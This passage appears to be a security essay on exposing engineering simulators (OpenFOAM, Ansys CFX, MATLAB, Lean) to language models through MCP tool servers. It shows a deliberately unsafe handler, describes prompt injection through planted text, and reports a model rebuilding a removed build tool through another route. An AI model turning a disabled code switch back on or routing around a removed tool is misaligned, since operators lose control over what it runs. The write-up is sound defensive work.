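The dollar sign inserts the value of an earlier entry, so the simulator saves results every 1,000 steps. According to CFD Direct's *What are the syntax rules for OpenFOAM files?*, the text after `#calc` may use standard C++ functions. A related directive, `#codeStream`, accepts longer pieces of C++:

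```
writeInterval  #codeStream
{
    code
    #{
        os << 5000 / 5;
    #};
};
```

OpenFOAM added `#codeStream` in version 2.0.0 and allows it in any input file. The v2412 source file *dynamicCode.C* shows that OpenFOAM copies the C++ code into a prepared source file, compiles it into a shared library with its build tool `wmake`, and loads that library into the running program. The code then runs with all the solver's permissions.

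OpenFOAM also stores a digest, a short fingerprint of the C++ source, so that it can skip compilation next time. The digest doesn't cover the compiled library, so a downloaded case could pair harmless source code with a library built from different code, and reading the source wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

Case files can also run commands through function objects, which are add-ons that do extra tasks during a simulation, such as recording the pressure at one point. The function object `systemCall` runs a list of commands at every time step, whenever the solver saves results, or at the end of the run. OpenFOAM's *systemCall Class Reference* notes that these commands normally go through a shell, so the solver can start a shell even if the handler launched the solver without one. The sample on that page prints the user's `.bashrc`, a file of personal shell settings.

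Some features read files without running code. `#include` inserts another file, and a macro can fetch a single value from another file. The macro begins with a dollar sign, so a filter that checks only for `#` would miss it.

### The switch and its defaults

OpenFOAM's `allowSystemOperations` setting controls these features. CFD Direct's *Where are the global settings for OpenFOAM?* explains that turning it off disables the compilation of inline calculations and other inline code. `systemCall` also requires the setting to be on.

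In July 2013 subhsngh (2013), in *problem running potential foam*, posted an error from version 2.2.0, which did not compile C++ in a mesh file because the feature was off by default. Later releases ship with it on. For example, the setting is 1 in *controlDict*, the settings file in Debian's package of v1912. In February 2026 Cisco's security researchers registered the default in v2506 as a vulnerability, CVE-2025-61982, with a severity of 7.8. Their report, Talos' *OpenCFD OpenFOAM Code Stream directive arbitrary code execution vulnerability* (2026), adds that v2506 runs the code even if the setting is missing.

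| Version | `allowSystemOperations` | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2.0 | off | subhsngh |
| v1912 | on in the settings file | Debian |
| v2412 | off if the entry is missing | OpenFOAM |
| v2506 | on, even if the entry is missing | Talos |
| v14 (Foundation) | on in the settings file | CFD Direct |

The entries for v2412 and v2506 may reflect a change between the two releases, or the researchers may have removed the setting from one file while OpenFOAM still found it in another, since it combines several settings files. The infrastructure notes for the June 2026 release, *v2606*, mention no change to the switch. An error message in the Foundation's source file *systemCall.C* still describes system calls as "not enabled by default". An operator should explicitly set the switch to 0 and then check that OpenFOAM refuses a harmless `#calc`.

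In *Bug#1128475*, Bonaccorso (2026) wasn't sure that anything could be done beyond documenting the setting more prominently. Debian's *CVE-2025-61982* lists the packages as vulnerable and unfixed, and rates the issue as minor. That rating seems fair for engineers who write their own cases, but it is too low for a server that runs cases from a model or a public archive.

#### Keeping the switch off

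When the switch is off, the error message in v2412 includes instructions for turning it on by adding a line to one of three settings files, two of which are in the user's home folder. A model that can edit files and is trying to fix a failed run may well follow these instructions, even without an attacker. The settings therefore have to be in files that the solver's account can't change, and the account shouldn't have a home folder where it can add new settings files.

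In v14, a case can also contain its own `configDict`, which overrides global settings for that case. CFD Direct's example is overriding the units of measurement, but it doesn't rule out overriding the code switch, so operators of v14 should test whether a case can turn that switch back on.

Turning the switch off breaks the pipe and aerofoil examples in OpenFOAM's own tutorials, because they use `#calc`. OpenCFD's edition has an alternative, `#eval`, which calculates without compiling anything. The switch is not a sandbox, because `#include` still works and a function object can still name a compiled library for OpenFOAM to load. The documentation describes the switch as a control on compilation and system calls, so nobody should rely on it to block a library that arrived with a downloaded case.

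### How much of the case the model writes

Published OpenFOAM servers range from a few numbers in a fixed template to complete cases written by the model.

With vCFD, an engineer runs simulations by voice. In the project's example, the model creates a case from a template called `hagen_poiseuille`, which describes smooth flow through a pipe, then sets the radius to 0.05 and the average speed to 0.1. Other tools build the mesh, start the solver and summarise the results. The template supplies nearly all of the case's text, and the model supplies two numbers and a name. The README doesn't describe any checks on the name. The project's Docker setup uses v2506, which lets input files run code by default, so text in place of the radius or speed could run as code if the handler doesn't check that both are numbers.

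`openfoam-mcp`, by iLab, gives the model more freedom. Many of its 20 tools only calculate values, such as a suitable cell size near a wall. `scaffold_case` writes a complete case from one of three solver templates, and `generate_blockmesh` writes a mesh file for one of four shapes with given dimensions. But `set_dict_entry` can change any keyword in a dictionary, `set_boundary_condition` can insert entries in the field files, and several tools accept a path. Another tool runs OpenFOAM utilities from a whitelist.

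The project's README describes its dictionary editing as safe but doesn't define "safe". If `set_dict_entry` writes the model's value unchanged, the whitelist of utilities gives little protection, because the model could use one permitted tool to write code and another to run it. Even `blockMesh`, which only builds the mesh, runs code it finds in its input, as the refused mesh file from 2013 shows.

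Reading a case file can also be risky. `read_dict` uses OpenFOAM's `foamDictionary` program, which in OpenCFD's edition carries out directives as it reads a file, unless the caller passes an option to prevent this. Without that option, looking up one value in a downloaded case could compile and run C++ code contained in the case.

In Foam-Agent, at the other end of the range, the model writes nearly everything. *Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that plan the case's files, write them, run the simulation and correct the files after an error. The agents can also write Python scripts to make pictures and job scripts for computing clusters. Other hosts can call these functions through MCP.

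This freedom let Foam-Agent attempt 110 tasks, including combustion and shock waves, most of which a server with a pipe template couldn't attempt. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it produced a simulation that ran in 88.2% of cases. MetaOpenFOAM, an earlier system, reached 55.5% with the same model. Without the agent that corrects errors, Foam-Agent's rate fell to between 45% and 57%. These are not rates of correct answers, because a simulation that runs can still be wrong.

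A server like this falls under the third design rule because its operator has in effect given the model a compiler. Turning off `allowSystemOperations` would help with the case files but not with the Python and job scripts.

### Rebuilding a pipe-flow tool

nanoHUB, a site that hosts simulation programs for nanotechnology, has a guide for developers who offer such programs through a tool server. nanoHUB's *Security and input hardening* treats tool arguments, files, solver output and values from other tools as untrusted. Its advice is general, and OpenFOAM is a demanding test for it.

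Suppose a tool called `run_pipe_flow(inlet_speed, cell_count, steps, turbulence_model)` simulates water in a straight pipe ten centimetres wide. `steps` is the number of rounds of calculation, and `turbulence_model` selects the equations that approximate the small swirls in the water. The developer has prepared a template case whose files get their variable values from a single file, `runSettings`. The pipe's cross-section always has 500 cells, so the number of cells along its length is `cell_count` divided by 500.

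This version works, and nearly every line of it is unsafe:

```python
def run_pipe_flow(inlet_speed: str, cell_count: str,
                  steps: str, turbulence_model: str):
    case = f"/cases/{turbulence_model}_{inlet_speed}"
    os.system(f"cp -r /templates/pipe {case}")
    with open(f"{case}/system/runSettings", "w") as file:
        file.write(f'inletSpeed       {inlet_speed};\n'
                   f'cellsAlong       #calc "{cell_count} / 500";\n'
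                   f'steps            {steps};\n'
                   f'turbulenceModel  {turbulence_model};\n')
    os.system(f"cd {case} && blockMesh > log && simpleFoam >> log")
    return open(f"{case}/log").read()
```

The speed and the turbulence model become part of two shell commands and a path. All four arguments go into the settings file as text, and `cell_count` goes straight into a C++ expression. An ordinary bug also makes runs with the same speed and turbulence model but different meshes use the same folder, so their files get mixed up.

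#### Starting the solver

The developer can replace the `cp` command with Python's own copying function and start the two OpenFOAM programs like this:

```python
def run_limited(program, run_dir):
    with open(run_dir / "run.log", "ab") as log:
        process = subprocess.Popen(
            [program], cwd=run_dir, env=FOAM_ENV, shell=False,
            stdout=log, stderr=subprocess.STDOUT,
            start_new_session=True)
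        try:
            code = process.wait(timeout=MAX_SECONDS)
        except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
            os.killpg(process.pid, signal.SIGKILL)
            process.wait()
            raise Refused("the run exceeded its time limit")
    require(code == 0, "the solver stopped with an error")
```

`program` is a fixed path from the server's configuration, and the argument vector contains nothing from the model. `Refused` and `require` produce errors with fixed text. `FOAM_ENV` holds only the environment variables that OpenFOAM needs. It sets the home folder to an empty one that the solver can't write to, so that a stray settings file can't turn the code switch back on.

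nanoHUB's guide says the server should stop the whole process tree when a run times out, including any programs that the solver started. However, the guide's sample call uses Python's simpler `subprocess.run` with a timeout, which kills only the program it started. Here, `start_new_session` and `killpg` stop the other programs too, on Unix, if they stay in the same process group. A complete server would do the same when the user cancels a run.

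The model can still run code, though, because `runSettings` hasn't changed. OpenFOAM will compile whatever C++ the model writes as `cell_count`.

#### Typed placeholders

nanoHUB recommends a template with typed placeholders, which are gaps that accept only a certain kind of value:

```python
MODELS = {"k-epsilon": "kEpsilon", "k-omega-sst": "kOmegaSST"}

SETTINGS = """\
inletSpeed       {speed:.6g};
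cellsAlong       {along:d};
steps            {steps:d};
turbulenceModel  {model};
"""
```

The format code `:d` accepts only whole numbers and `:.6g` only numbers, so Python raises an error if a string reaches either placeholder. The remaining placeholder takes a word from the `MODELS` table, so model-written text never gets into the file. The handler also does the division by 500, so the case no longer needs `#calc` and the operator can turn off the code switch.

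A simple type check can accept bad values. Python treats `True` as the number 1, so an ordinary integer check accepts it. Python's JSON parser also accepts `NaN` ("not a number"). Any greater-than or less-than comparison with `NaN` is false, so a handler that only rejects speeds above 10 lets it through. Requiring the speed to lie between two limits keeps it out. nanoHUB calls for such checks in the handler as well as in the schema, since tests and other parts of the server can call the handler directly.

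The lower limit can also keep the flow turbulent, which is what both turbulence models are meant for. At 0.1 metres per second, the flow in this pipe is well into the turbulent range. Much slower water would flow smoothly, and the models would give a plausible but wrong pressure drop.

If a tool needs free text, nanoHUB recommends limiting its length and characters, and refusing line breaks, comment marks, include directives and path syntax where the file format gives them a meaning. That condition matters because the list alone doesn't cover every character that is risky in OpenFOAM. OpenFOAM files mostly ignore line breaks, and a semicolon can end one entry and let another begin. If a keyword appears twice, OpenFOAM uses the last value, so text added after the speed could override an earlier setting without containing any code. Dollar signs and braces also have special meanings. If the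 engineer wants to give each run a title, the server can keep it in its own records and leave it out of the case.

#### A ceiling on the work

A run with 200,000 cells and 5,000 steps requires 1 billion cell-steps. If the operator has measured the machine's speed at about a million cell-steps per second, the run takes about 17 minutes. A ceiling of 2 billion cell-steps allows runs twice as long.

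Separate limits on each argument can't replace this check. A million cells may be reasonable for a short run, and 20,000 steps for a small mesh, but together they make 20 billion cell-steps, which take about five and a half hours. Such requests can happen without an attack. If a result looks inaccurate, a model may reasonably double both numbers, which turns the billion cell-steps into 4 billion.

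nanoHUB also wants the server to estimate the size of the output. For this tool that means roughly seven numbers per cell each time the solver saves its results: three for velocity, one for pressure and three for turbulence. At ten characters per number, 200,000 cells take up 14 megabytes. Saving once at the end is fine, but saving at every one of the 5,000 steps would fill 70 gigabytes. The template therefore fixes how often the solver saves, and the tool has no argument for it.

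The ceiling applies to each call, so a model that starts ten runs at once can use ten times the ceiling. The server therefore also needs a limit on simultaneous runs per user. The estimate is rough because some cases need more work per step than others, so `run_limited` still has a time limit.

#### Random handles instead of paths

The unsafe version built the folder's path from the model's text. In the repaired version, the server generates a random name for each run, creates the folder and returns the name as a run handle. Later calls, such as one to read the velocity at a point, must include that handle.

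The handle is then a tool argument like any other, so the server has to check it. The function in nanoHUB's guide accepts only a fixed prefix followed by 8 to 80 letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. This excludes dots and slashes, so the handle can't contain a path to another folder. The function also rejects symbolic links, which point elsewhere on the disk. Finally, it resolves the real path and confirms that it is an existing folder inside the one that holds all runs.

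The sample puts the main folder in the system's temporary directory and accepts one that already exists, so on a machine with several users, another user could create that folder first and control it. Putting the folder where only the server's account can write avoids this problem.

A random handle is hard to guess, but it can't serve as a password because it appears in the conversation and probably in log files. If several people use the server, nanoHUB requires a check that the run belongs to the authenticated user, and doesn't accept an MCP session identifier as proof of the user's identity.

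#### The repaired handler

Put together, the tool looks like this:

```python
def run_pipe_flow(inlet_speed, cell_count, steps, turbulence_model):
    require(type(inlet_speed) in (int, float)
            and 0.1 <= inlet_speed <= 10,
            "inlet_speed must be a number from 0.1 to 10")
    require(type(cell_count) is int
            and 10_000 <= cell_count <= 1_000_000
            and cell_count % 500 == 0,
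            "cell_count must be a multiple of 500, 10000 to 1000000")
    require(type(steps) is int and 1 <= steps <= 20_000,
            "steps must be a whole number from 1 to 20000")
    require(type(turbulence_model) is str
            and turbulence_model in MODELS,
            "turbulence_model must be k-epsilon or k-omega-sst")
    require(cell_count * steps <= 2_000_000_000,
            "cell_count times steps must not exceed 2 billion")

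    handle = "pipe_" + secrets.token_urlsafe(16)
    run_dir = RUN_ROOT / handle
    shutil.copytree(TEMPLATE, run_dir)
    (run_dir / "system" / "runSettings").write_text(SETTINGS.format(
        speed=inlet_speed, along=cell_count // 500,
        steps=steps, model=MODELS[turbulence_model]))

    run_limited(BLOCK_MESH, run_dir)
    run_limited(SIMPLE_FOAM, run_dir)
    return {"run_handle": handle, "inlet_speed": inlet_speed,
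            **read_results(run_dir)}
```

The server runs all the checks before it creates a folder, so a refused call leaves nothing behind. Half an hour is too long for a single tool call in many hosts, so a practical server would return the handle at once and let the model check progress later, much as `vCFD` does with its job numbers.

#### Errors and results

Every error message in the handler is fixed text that can include the permitted range but never the value the model sent. Python's own error messages often include the value. For example, when `float` can't convert a string to a number, its error message contains the string, so the server shouldn't forward that message.

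The unsafe version also returned the whole log. `read_results` instead extracts a few values, such as the pressure drop and whether the calculation converged. If a tool must return outside text, nanoHUB recommends shortening it and adding a fixed note that it is untrusted data. It also warns that the note alone doesn't prevent prompt injection.

#### Tests

nanoHUB asks for a test of each boundary. For the pipe tool and a companion that reads results, the list could begin like this:

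| Test | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Speed as text, `true` or `NaN` | fixed error, no new folder |
| Semicolon, line break, `#` or `$` in `turbulence_model` | fixed error that doesn't repeat the text |
| 200,000 cells and 5,000 steps | the run starts |
| 1,000,000 cells and 20,000 steps | fixed error about the 2 billion limit |
| Handle with `../`, an absolute path or a symbolic link | fixed error, no file read |
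| A dummy solver that starts another program and never ends | both programs stop at the time limit |
| A full disk or a very long log | fixed error or shortened output |
| A template with a harmless `#calc` | OpenFOAM refuses to compile it |

The last test isn't in the guide. It checks the code switch on the installed version of OpenFOAM, which seems necessary when the default differs between releases. This test needs a real copy of OpenFOAM. `vCFD` can run its tests with a mock simulator, which helps find mistakes in the handler but can't show what OpenFOAM does with a file.

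nanoHUB supplies a script that looks for problems in a server's code, and describes it as a warning system that can't prove a server safe.

### What the finished tool can no longer do

The model can no longer add an entry to a case file, choose a folder, pick a program or read the raw log. It can't run C++ or a system command through OpenFOAM, because the only parts of the case that vary are three numbers and a choice between two words. The switch that lets case files run code is also off, in case the developer later adds an unsafe placeholder.

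These restrictions also prevent much legitimate work. The tool can't simulate a bend, a rough wall, air instead of water, or a flow that changes over time. It can't open the engineer's existing cases either, which is probably the restriction people will complain about most. Somebody who knows OpenFOAM has to write a template for each new shape, and a tool that accepts outside cases would have to treat them as programs and run them in a sandbox.

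The model can still request the wrong run. Planted text in a document might cause it to use 3 metres per second when the engineer wanted 2, and the server would accept either. The handler therefore returns the speed with the results so the engineer can compare it with what they asked for. Returning the speed is safe because by then it can only be a number between 0.1 and 10.

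## Simulator servers that offer fixed actions and a run-code tool

The repaired pipe-flow tool is safe largely because it can simulate only one pipe. A company that sells a general simulator can hardly publish a server that limited, because its customers simulate different shapes to answer different questions. Ansys and MathWorks, two large makers of engineering software, let the model write code for whatever their other tools don't cover.

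### Ansys's CFX server

CFX is a commercial flow simulator in three parts: CFX-Pre sets up a case, CFX Solver calculates it, and CFD-Post displays the results. Python scripts can control all three through a library called PyCFX, and the MCP server from Ansys gives a model access to that library through seven tools:

| Tool | What the model supplies |
| --- | --- |
| `connect` | connection options |
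| `disconnect`, `session_status` | nothing |
| `cfx_workflow` | an action name and its parameters |
| `cfx_model_context` | a query name, its parameters and a maximum number of items |
| `validate_code`, `run_code` | Python code |

`cfx_workflow` resembles an action whitelist. Glama's *Ansys CFX-MCP* lists eight actions. In a routine run, the model starts CFX-Pre with `start_pre`, loads a mesh with `import_mesh` and uses `write_def` to write the definition file that the solver reads. It then runs the solver with `start_solver` and `wait_solver`, finds the output with `get_results_file` and opens CFD-Post with `open_post`. The eighth action is `status`.

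It is less clear how strictly the server enforces the list. According to a review on Glama, printed below the README from Ansys, the schema does not declare the action names as an `enum`. They appear only in the tool's description, which a validator ignores. The handler probably rejects unknown names, because it needs code to run for each action. But if it looks the name up as a method of a Python object, the model can call methods that nobody meant to offer, as with `getattr(np, statistic)`.

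The `params` argument is a bigger concern because its schema accepts any object. The schema gives file paths, launch options and timeout settings as examples, and each needs its own check in the handler. A path has to stay inside a permitted folder, a timeout needs a maximum, and a launch option may end up on the solver's command line, where it could cause option injection. The README describes no such checks. Ansys could make the rules visible by splitting `cfx_workflow` into eight small tools, so that `wait_solver` takes a number with an upper limit and `import_mesh` takes a file handle. Eight definitions would take up more of the model's context, which is probably why Ansys chose what the README calls a compact tool.

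`connect` has a similar gap. It forwards options, including a network address, to the program that controls CFX. If the handler doesn't check the address, text planted in a document could lead the model to connect to a stranger's computer and send the engineer's case there.

None of the eight actions sets an inlet speed, chooses a fluid or places a wall. For a new case, the model has to do these things through `run_code`, unless an engineer has already set the case up. `run_code` executes Python in a session where the objects `pre`, `solver` and `post` stand for the three parts of CFX, and it returns whatever the code prints. The session keeps its variables between calls. The server checks the code's syntax tree before running it, guards imports and limits the built-in functions. The model can also use `validate_code` to check code without running it.

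The Ansys README describes a Python-level restriction and warns that it "is not an operating-system or container sandbox." That warning is more useful to an operator than a function name like `safe_eval`. The README also calls the code "reviewed" Python, but `run_code` takes only the code itself, so the server can't check whether anyone has reviewed it.

Ansys offers a server for MAPDL, a simulator for stress and heat in solid parts. On its package page, Ansys advertises that the server can run arbitrary Python in a persistent session, as well as MAPDL's own commands. One of those commands, `/SYS`, passes a line of text to the operating system, so the model could still run shell commands if an operator turned off only Python.

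### MathWorks's MATLAB server

MATLAB is a numerical programming language that engineers use to write simulations and analyse the results. MathWorks' *MATLAB MCP Core Server* describes five tools. One lists the computer's MATLAB version and add-ons, and `check_matlab_code` checks a script for errors and poor style without running it. The other three run code. `evaluate_matlab_code` accepts any string of MATLAB code, while `run_matlab_file` and `run_matlab_test_file` accept the path of a script. The README mentions no restriction on what the code may do.

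MATLAB code can start other programs using built-in features. The `system` function passes a command to the operating system's shell and returns the output, and an exclamation mark at the start of a line does much the same. Engineers use these features for ordinary jobs, such as starting an external simulator from a script.

In *Experiments with Claude code and MATLAB MCP Core Server*, a MATLAB user describes giving the model a separate file tool restricted to one folder, `Documents/MATLAB`. The model could still run system-level commands through `evaluate_matlab_code`, because MATLAB ran with the user's own permissions and the folder restriction applied only to the file tool.

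The choice of folder also creates a risk. On a Mac, MATLAB by default looks in `Documents/MATLAB`, among other places, for a script named `startup.m`, which it runs every time it starts. A model with only the file tool could write that script, and MATLAB would run it the next time the user opened the program.

The MATLAB server's `initial-working-folder` setting determines only the folder in which MATLAB starts, though an operator could mistake it for a restriction.

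### Why such a server amounts to a shell

The argument for treating these servers like a shell has three premises:

1. The model chooses the code that the server runs.
2. The language can start other programs, or write files that another program will later run.
3. Nothing outside the language stops it.

If all three conditions are true, anyone who can influence the model can do whatever a person with a shell could do under the same user account. The MATLAB server meets all three on an ordinary laptop. Whether the same is true of the CFX server depends on how much the syntax-tree check prevents.

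The conclusion applies to the whole server, even if only one tool runs code. The model chooses from a single list of all the tools, so an attacker who plants text can request `run_code` as easily as `cfx_workflow`. Once one tool can do everything the account can, tighter checks on the other six don't reduce what an attacker can achieve.

The narrow tools are still useful against accidents. A model that imports a mesh through `cfx_workflow` can't make a mistake in a script, and a user can approve such calls quickly and save their attention for the code. In the description of `run_code`, Ansys tells the model to prefer the other tools where they suffice, but this is only advice, and planted text can contradict it.

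#### The warning in the MCP specification

The overview page of Model Context Protocol states more broadly that tools "represent arbitrary code execution and must be treated with appropriate caution." This sentence was in the previous edition, Model Context Protocol (2025), and the maintainers kept it in the text they prepared for the July 2026 revision.

Taken literally, the sentence is wrong about many tools. Neither the repaired `run_pipe_flow` nor a tool that looks up the weather can run code of the caller's choice. But the advice that follows the sentence is for hosts and their users, and a host has only a tool's name, description and schema. As the file-writing tool in bytebot showed, these may reveal nothing about what the handler does. Under the specification, hosts should distrust a server's description of its own tools unless they trust the server. A host with no other information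 should treat a tool as able to run any code.

A server's author can read the handler and describe more exactly what each tool can do. If authors also label every tool as arbitrary code execution, operators can't tell which servers most urgently need a sandbox.

### The objection from syntax-tree checks

Ansys's check is meant to keep code from starting programs or writing files that run later, and it could succeed. If the check permitted only certain PyCFX calls and tested their arguments, `run_code` would in effect be an action whitelist written in Python. The README lists the kinds of check the server makes but not the calls it allows.

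Such a list is hard to get right even for plain Python, where code can reach a removed function through the links between objects. Permitted libraries can also contain functions that need restricting. Glama's *validate code* reproduces the list of permitted imports from a server for build123d, a Python library for designing solid parts. The list includes NumPy, a numerical library that can also write files. This is fine for the tool's purpose, which is to catch obvious mistakes before a long script runs, but a security boundary would also need rules for NumPy's functions.

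A simulator makes the problem harder because `pre`, `solver` and `post` connect to programs that read their own languages. For example, CFX's command language can contain lines of Perl, a general programming language that can start other programs. A checker that parses Python treats this Perl as just a string. If any permitted call passes such text to CFX-Pre, or makes it replay a recorded session file, the checker has to analyze that text too or refuse the call.

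CFX can also load compiled code. The University of Manchester tells people who run CFX on its computing cluster to load a compiler if they want to build their own Fortran routines into a simulation. The definition file then refers to the compiled routine, and the solver loads it. A Python script that opens such a case and starts the solver contains nothing suspicious, and neither does a `start_solver` call. Even the fixed actions may therefore run a stranger's code if the case and its compiled routines came from a downloaded archive.

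For these reasons, an operator should take Ansys's sentence about the missing sandbox literally. The check will stop many accidents, such as a model deleting files to free up disk space. It could replace a sandbox only if someone showed that each call it permits cannot reach another program.

### The objection from human approval

MathWorks relies on the user instead. In the README, it asks users to "thoroughly review and validate all tool calls" and to proceed only when confident that a call will do exactly what they expect. A person who reads and understands every line before it runs has chosen the code, so the first premise no longer holds. This can work for a ten-line calculation and a user who is fluent in MATLAB.

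Approval works less well for `run_matlab_file` because the call contains only a path. The user approves a file name, and the model may have changed the file's contents since the user last looked.

Even a call that shows all its code can do something the user doesn't expect. With `evaluate_matlab_code`, the model also supplies a project folder, which becomes MATLAB's current folder. MATLAB searches that folder for functions before its own toolboxes. If a downloaded project contains a file called `mean.m`, a line that appears to calculate an average will run that file. The CFX server has a related weakness. If one approved script redefines a function, the new definition stays in place for later calls that look harmless, as it does in CP-Agent's persistent session.

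The number of calls matters too. In *Releasing the MATLAB MCP Core Server on GitHub*, Paul presents the server as a way to avoid copying code from a chat window into MATLAB and errors back. Copying was tedious, but it also put the code in front of the user. With the server, a model may run a script, read the error, change two lines and run it again, many times in an afternoon. The MATLAB user who tested system commands noted that approval can be for one call or forever. After permanent approval, the model again chooses which code runs. The announcement warns newcomers about combining code from a language model, code execution and access to their files.

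An MCP host that offers permanent approval breaks no formal requirement of the specification. The overview in Model Context Protocol states that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but this "must" is in lower case, and the specification gives such words formal force only when they are in capitals. The page on tools uses a weaker word in capitals, stating that there SHOULD always be a human who can deny a call. The overview also states that the protocol can't enforce these principles.

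Approval is worth having, and a careful operator would also want it if the model had an actual shell. It is therefore one of the measures the third design rule calls for, and using it does not exempt a server from the rule.

### The objection that the user already has a shell

An engineer can already start any program on their own laptop, so `run_code` gives them no new rights there, and calling it a security problem may seem odd. Most people who use the MATLAB server are probably in this position, because the licence terms in MathWorks' README limit it to personal installations. The lack of new rights also helps explain why Sun and colleagues don't count such tools as vulnerable.

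But other people's words can influence the code too. If someone plants a sentence in a case archive or a forum answer, the model may act on it through the server, using the engineer's permissions. Without the server, that sentence would do nothing unless a person acted on it.

Ansys Mechanical, a program for analysing solid structures, poses a similar risk because its project files can contain Python code that runs when certain events occur. Ansys' *Python Code* warns that this code has the same privileges as Mechanical itself and that unreliable code could delete data or install unwanted software. For this reason, Mechanical doesn't connect such code at launch unless the user has turned on a setting. Ansys avoids running a stranger's code automatically even though Mechanical's users also have a shell on their computers. The CFX server, by contrast, includes `run_code` in its default set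 of tools.

The objection does not hold when the server runs on a different machine from the user. The CFX server can accept calls over HTTP, and Ansys advises operators to use this only on trusted networks or behind a system that provides authentication and encryption. Otherwise anyone who can reach the port can run Python under the server's account, including people with no login on that machine.

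### Making a premise false

The conclusion no longer applies if an operator removes `run_code`. Some hosts let users switch off individual tools. The current revision of the Model Context Protocol also lets a server vary its list of tools with the caller's authorisation, so it could offer `run_code` only to certain engineers. The server also has to refuse calls to the tool from anyone else, because a client can still call a hidden tool by name.

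A gateway, which is a separate program in front of the server, can block calls to `run_code`. According to the release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), each HTTP request now carries the tool's name in a header, so the gateway doesn't need to read the rest of the message. Glama lists the CFX server under the November 2025 revision, which didn't have this header. This check also doesn't protect a local server that communicates with its host directly.

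With `run_code` removed, the weakest tool in the CFX server would probably be `cfx_workflow`, which takes free-form parameters, and the operator would have to review how its handler checks paths and launch options. The model could also no longer set up new cases, which is the main reason many engineers install the server.

An operator who wants to keep `run_code` can restrict the process from outside, so the last premise is false. Commercial simulators are harder to sandbox because they often have to contact a licence server before they start, and the sandbox must allow that connection while blocking others. The MATLAB user thought a Docker container might work with the licence check but hadn't tried it.

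### A test for any server

The same reasoning gives a short test that works for servers of any kind. For each tool, the reader answers these questions:

1. What text reaches the tool from the model, or from files that the operator didn't write?
2. Which programs will read that text, now or later, and can any of them run it as code?
3. If one can, what limits that code from outside the program?

If no program can run the text as code, the tool does not allow arbitrary code execution. If one can, the third design rule applies to the server, and the answer to the last question shows whether the operator already complies. "I don't know" should count as yes when the question is whether a program can run the text, since a wrong guess in that direction creates only some extra work. Tools that share files need to be assessed together as well as separately.

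#### A mesh-quality report

Suppose `mesh_report(run_handle)` counts the cells in a mesh, finds the most distorted one and returns a few numbers. The model supplies only a handle, which the server looks up. If the server built the mesh from its own template, no outside text reaches any program, and the tool passes.

The result changes if users can upload OpenFOAM cases. OpenFOAM's mesh checker reads the case's `controlDict`, which can contain C++ code. If the switch that allows this code is on, a tool that appears only to read a mesh and return numbers can run code from an uploaded case. The tool's name and schema are the same whether or not users can upload cases, so the reader has to find out where the cases come from.

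#### A file writer

`write_file(path, text)` runs nothing itself, so a reviewer can easily approve it by mistake. If it accepts any path, the model can write MATLAB's `startup.m` or replace a script that the server loads the next time it starts. In both cases a program later runs the model's text as code, so the tool fails the review.

Restricting the path to one folder helps only if nothing runs files from that folder. MathWorks's server has a tool, `run_matlab_file`, that accepts the path of any script, so if that server is on the same computer, the model can write a script with one tool and run it with the other. The pair fails the test even if the file writer would pass alone. nanoHUB recommends file names fixed by the server or a strict whitelist of names. A tool that can save text only as `notes.txt` passes if programs only ever display that file as text.

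#### A script runner

With `run_script(code)`, an interpreter runs a program written by the model. A syntax-tree check reliably restricts that program only if its developer can list everything the check permits and show that nothing on the list leads to another program or an executable file. Otherwise, safety depends on the limits outside the interpreter. If the process runs under the engineer's own account with full network access, giving the model this tool is equivalent to giving it a shell.

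A tool with the same purpose can pass if the model only names a script the operator wrote, as in `mcp-shell`. The reader then has to check that no other tool can edit those scripts and that no script runs the contents of a file the model can write.

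## A proof-checking server confined by the operating system

Lean is a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *AutoformBench*, asked nine language models to prove 341 theorems in it, taken from 24 advanced mathematical sources. The models worked through a tool server that offers no shell:

| Tool | What the model supplies |
| --- | --- |
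| File operations | a path inside the problem's folder, and text |
| `run_lean_code` | Lean code to try out in a session |
| `loogle_search` | a query for Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics |
| `build` | nothing; it always does the equivalent of `lake build Solution` |
| `submit_report` | "solved" or "unsolved", and a short comment |

Whitelisting `build` still lets the model run arbitrary code, even though the server's author wrote the complete command and the model can't change it. The command reads files that the model wrote with the file tools, and Lean can run code from those files. Arnal and colleagues therefore confine the server with a sandbox.

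### Why checking a proof runs code

Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies each logical step, treats a proof as data. Before the kernel receives the proof, though, Lean has to translate the file, and it runs some of the file's contents along the way. As The Lean Language Reference's *Interacting with Lean* explains, the `#eval` command compiles an expression and runs it as a program, including any reading or writing of files. A harmless example:

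```lean
theorem two_and_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl

#eval IO.FS.writeFile "note.txt" "Lean ran this line"
```

When `build` checks this file, Lean verifies the theorem and also creates `note.txt` in the problem's folder. Another line could read a password file or start a program.

Refusing files that contain `#eval` would not be enough, because a file can also run code through tactics. Tactics are programs that work out proof steps. Most Lean proofs use them, and a file can define its own. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that tactics can perform arbitrary actions when they run, and that building a hostile library can compromise the whole system. It puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious code.

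Limperg (2020) suggested a switch that would stop tactics from reading or writing anything. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's developers, replied that restrictions inside a language are almost impossible to make completely sound, and recommended sandboxing the entire Lean process. Python's maintainers give the same advice about `eval`.

Removing a tool from the list doesn't always stop a model from doing what the tool did. In one of the benchmark's experiments, Arnal and colleagues removed `build` on 72 problems, and on 26 of them GPT-5.6 Sol reconstructed the build command through the Lean session. They don't describe how, but Lean code can start other programs. The model had no hostile instructions and found another way to do something useful.

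Removing only the Lean session would not make the server safe either, because `build` still runs the model's files. Removing both would eliminate the attack surface, but the models solved few problems without them. Sol solved 4 of the 72 problems, compared with 43 or 44 with all tools, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 1, compared with 36 to 38.

### The Bubblewrap settings

Each tool-server process in AutoformBench runs under Bubblewrap, a Linux program that starts another program with a restricted view of the machine. According to its manual, Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, the sandbox begins with an empty file system, and the operator adds folders one at a time. This makes it a whitelist, so the server cannot reach a folder that the operator forgets to add.

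Arnal and colleagues describe their settings in words. A command with the same properties could look like this, with made-up folder names:

```python
SANDBOX = [
    "/usr/bin/bwrap", "--unshare-all",
    "--bind", workspace, "/work",
    "--ro-bind", "/usr", "/usr",
    "--symlink", "usr/lib64", "/lib64",
    "--ro-bind", "/opt/lean", "/opt/lean",
    "--proc", "/proc", "--dev", "/dev",
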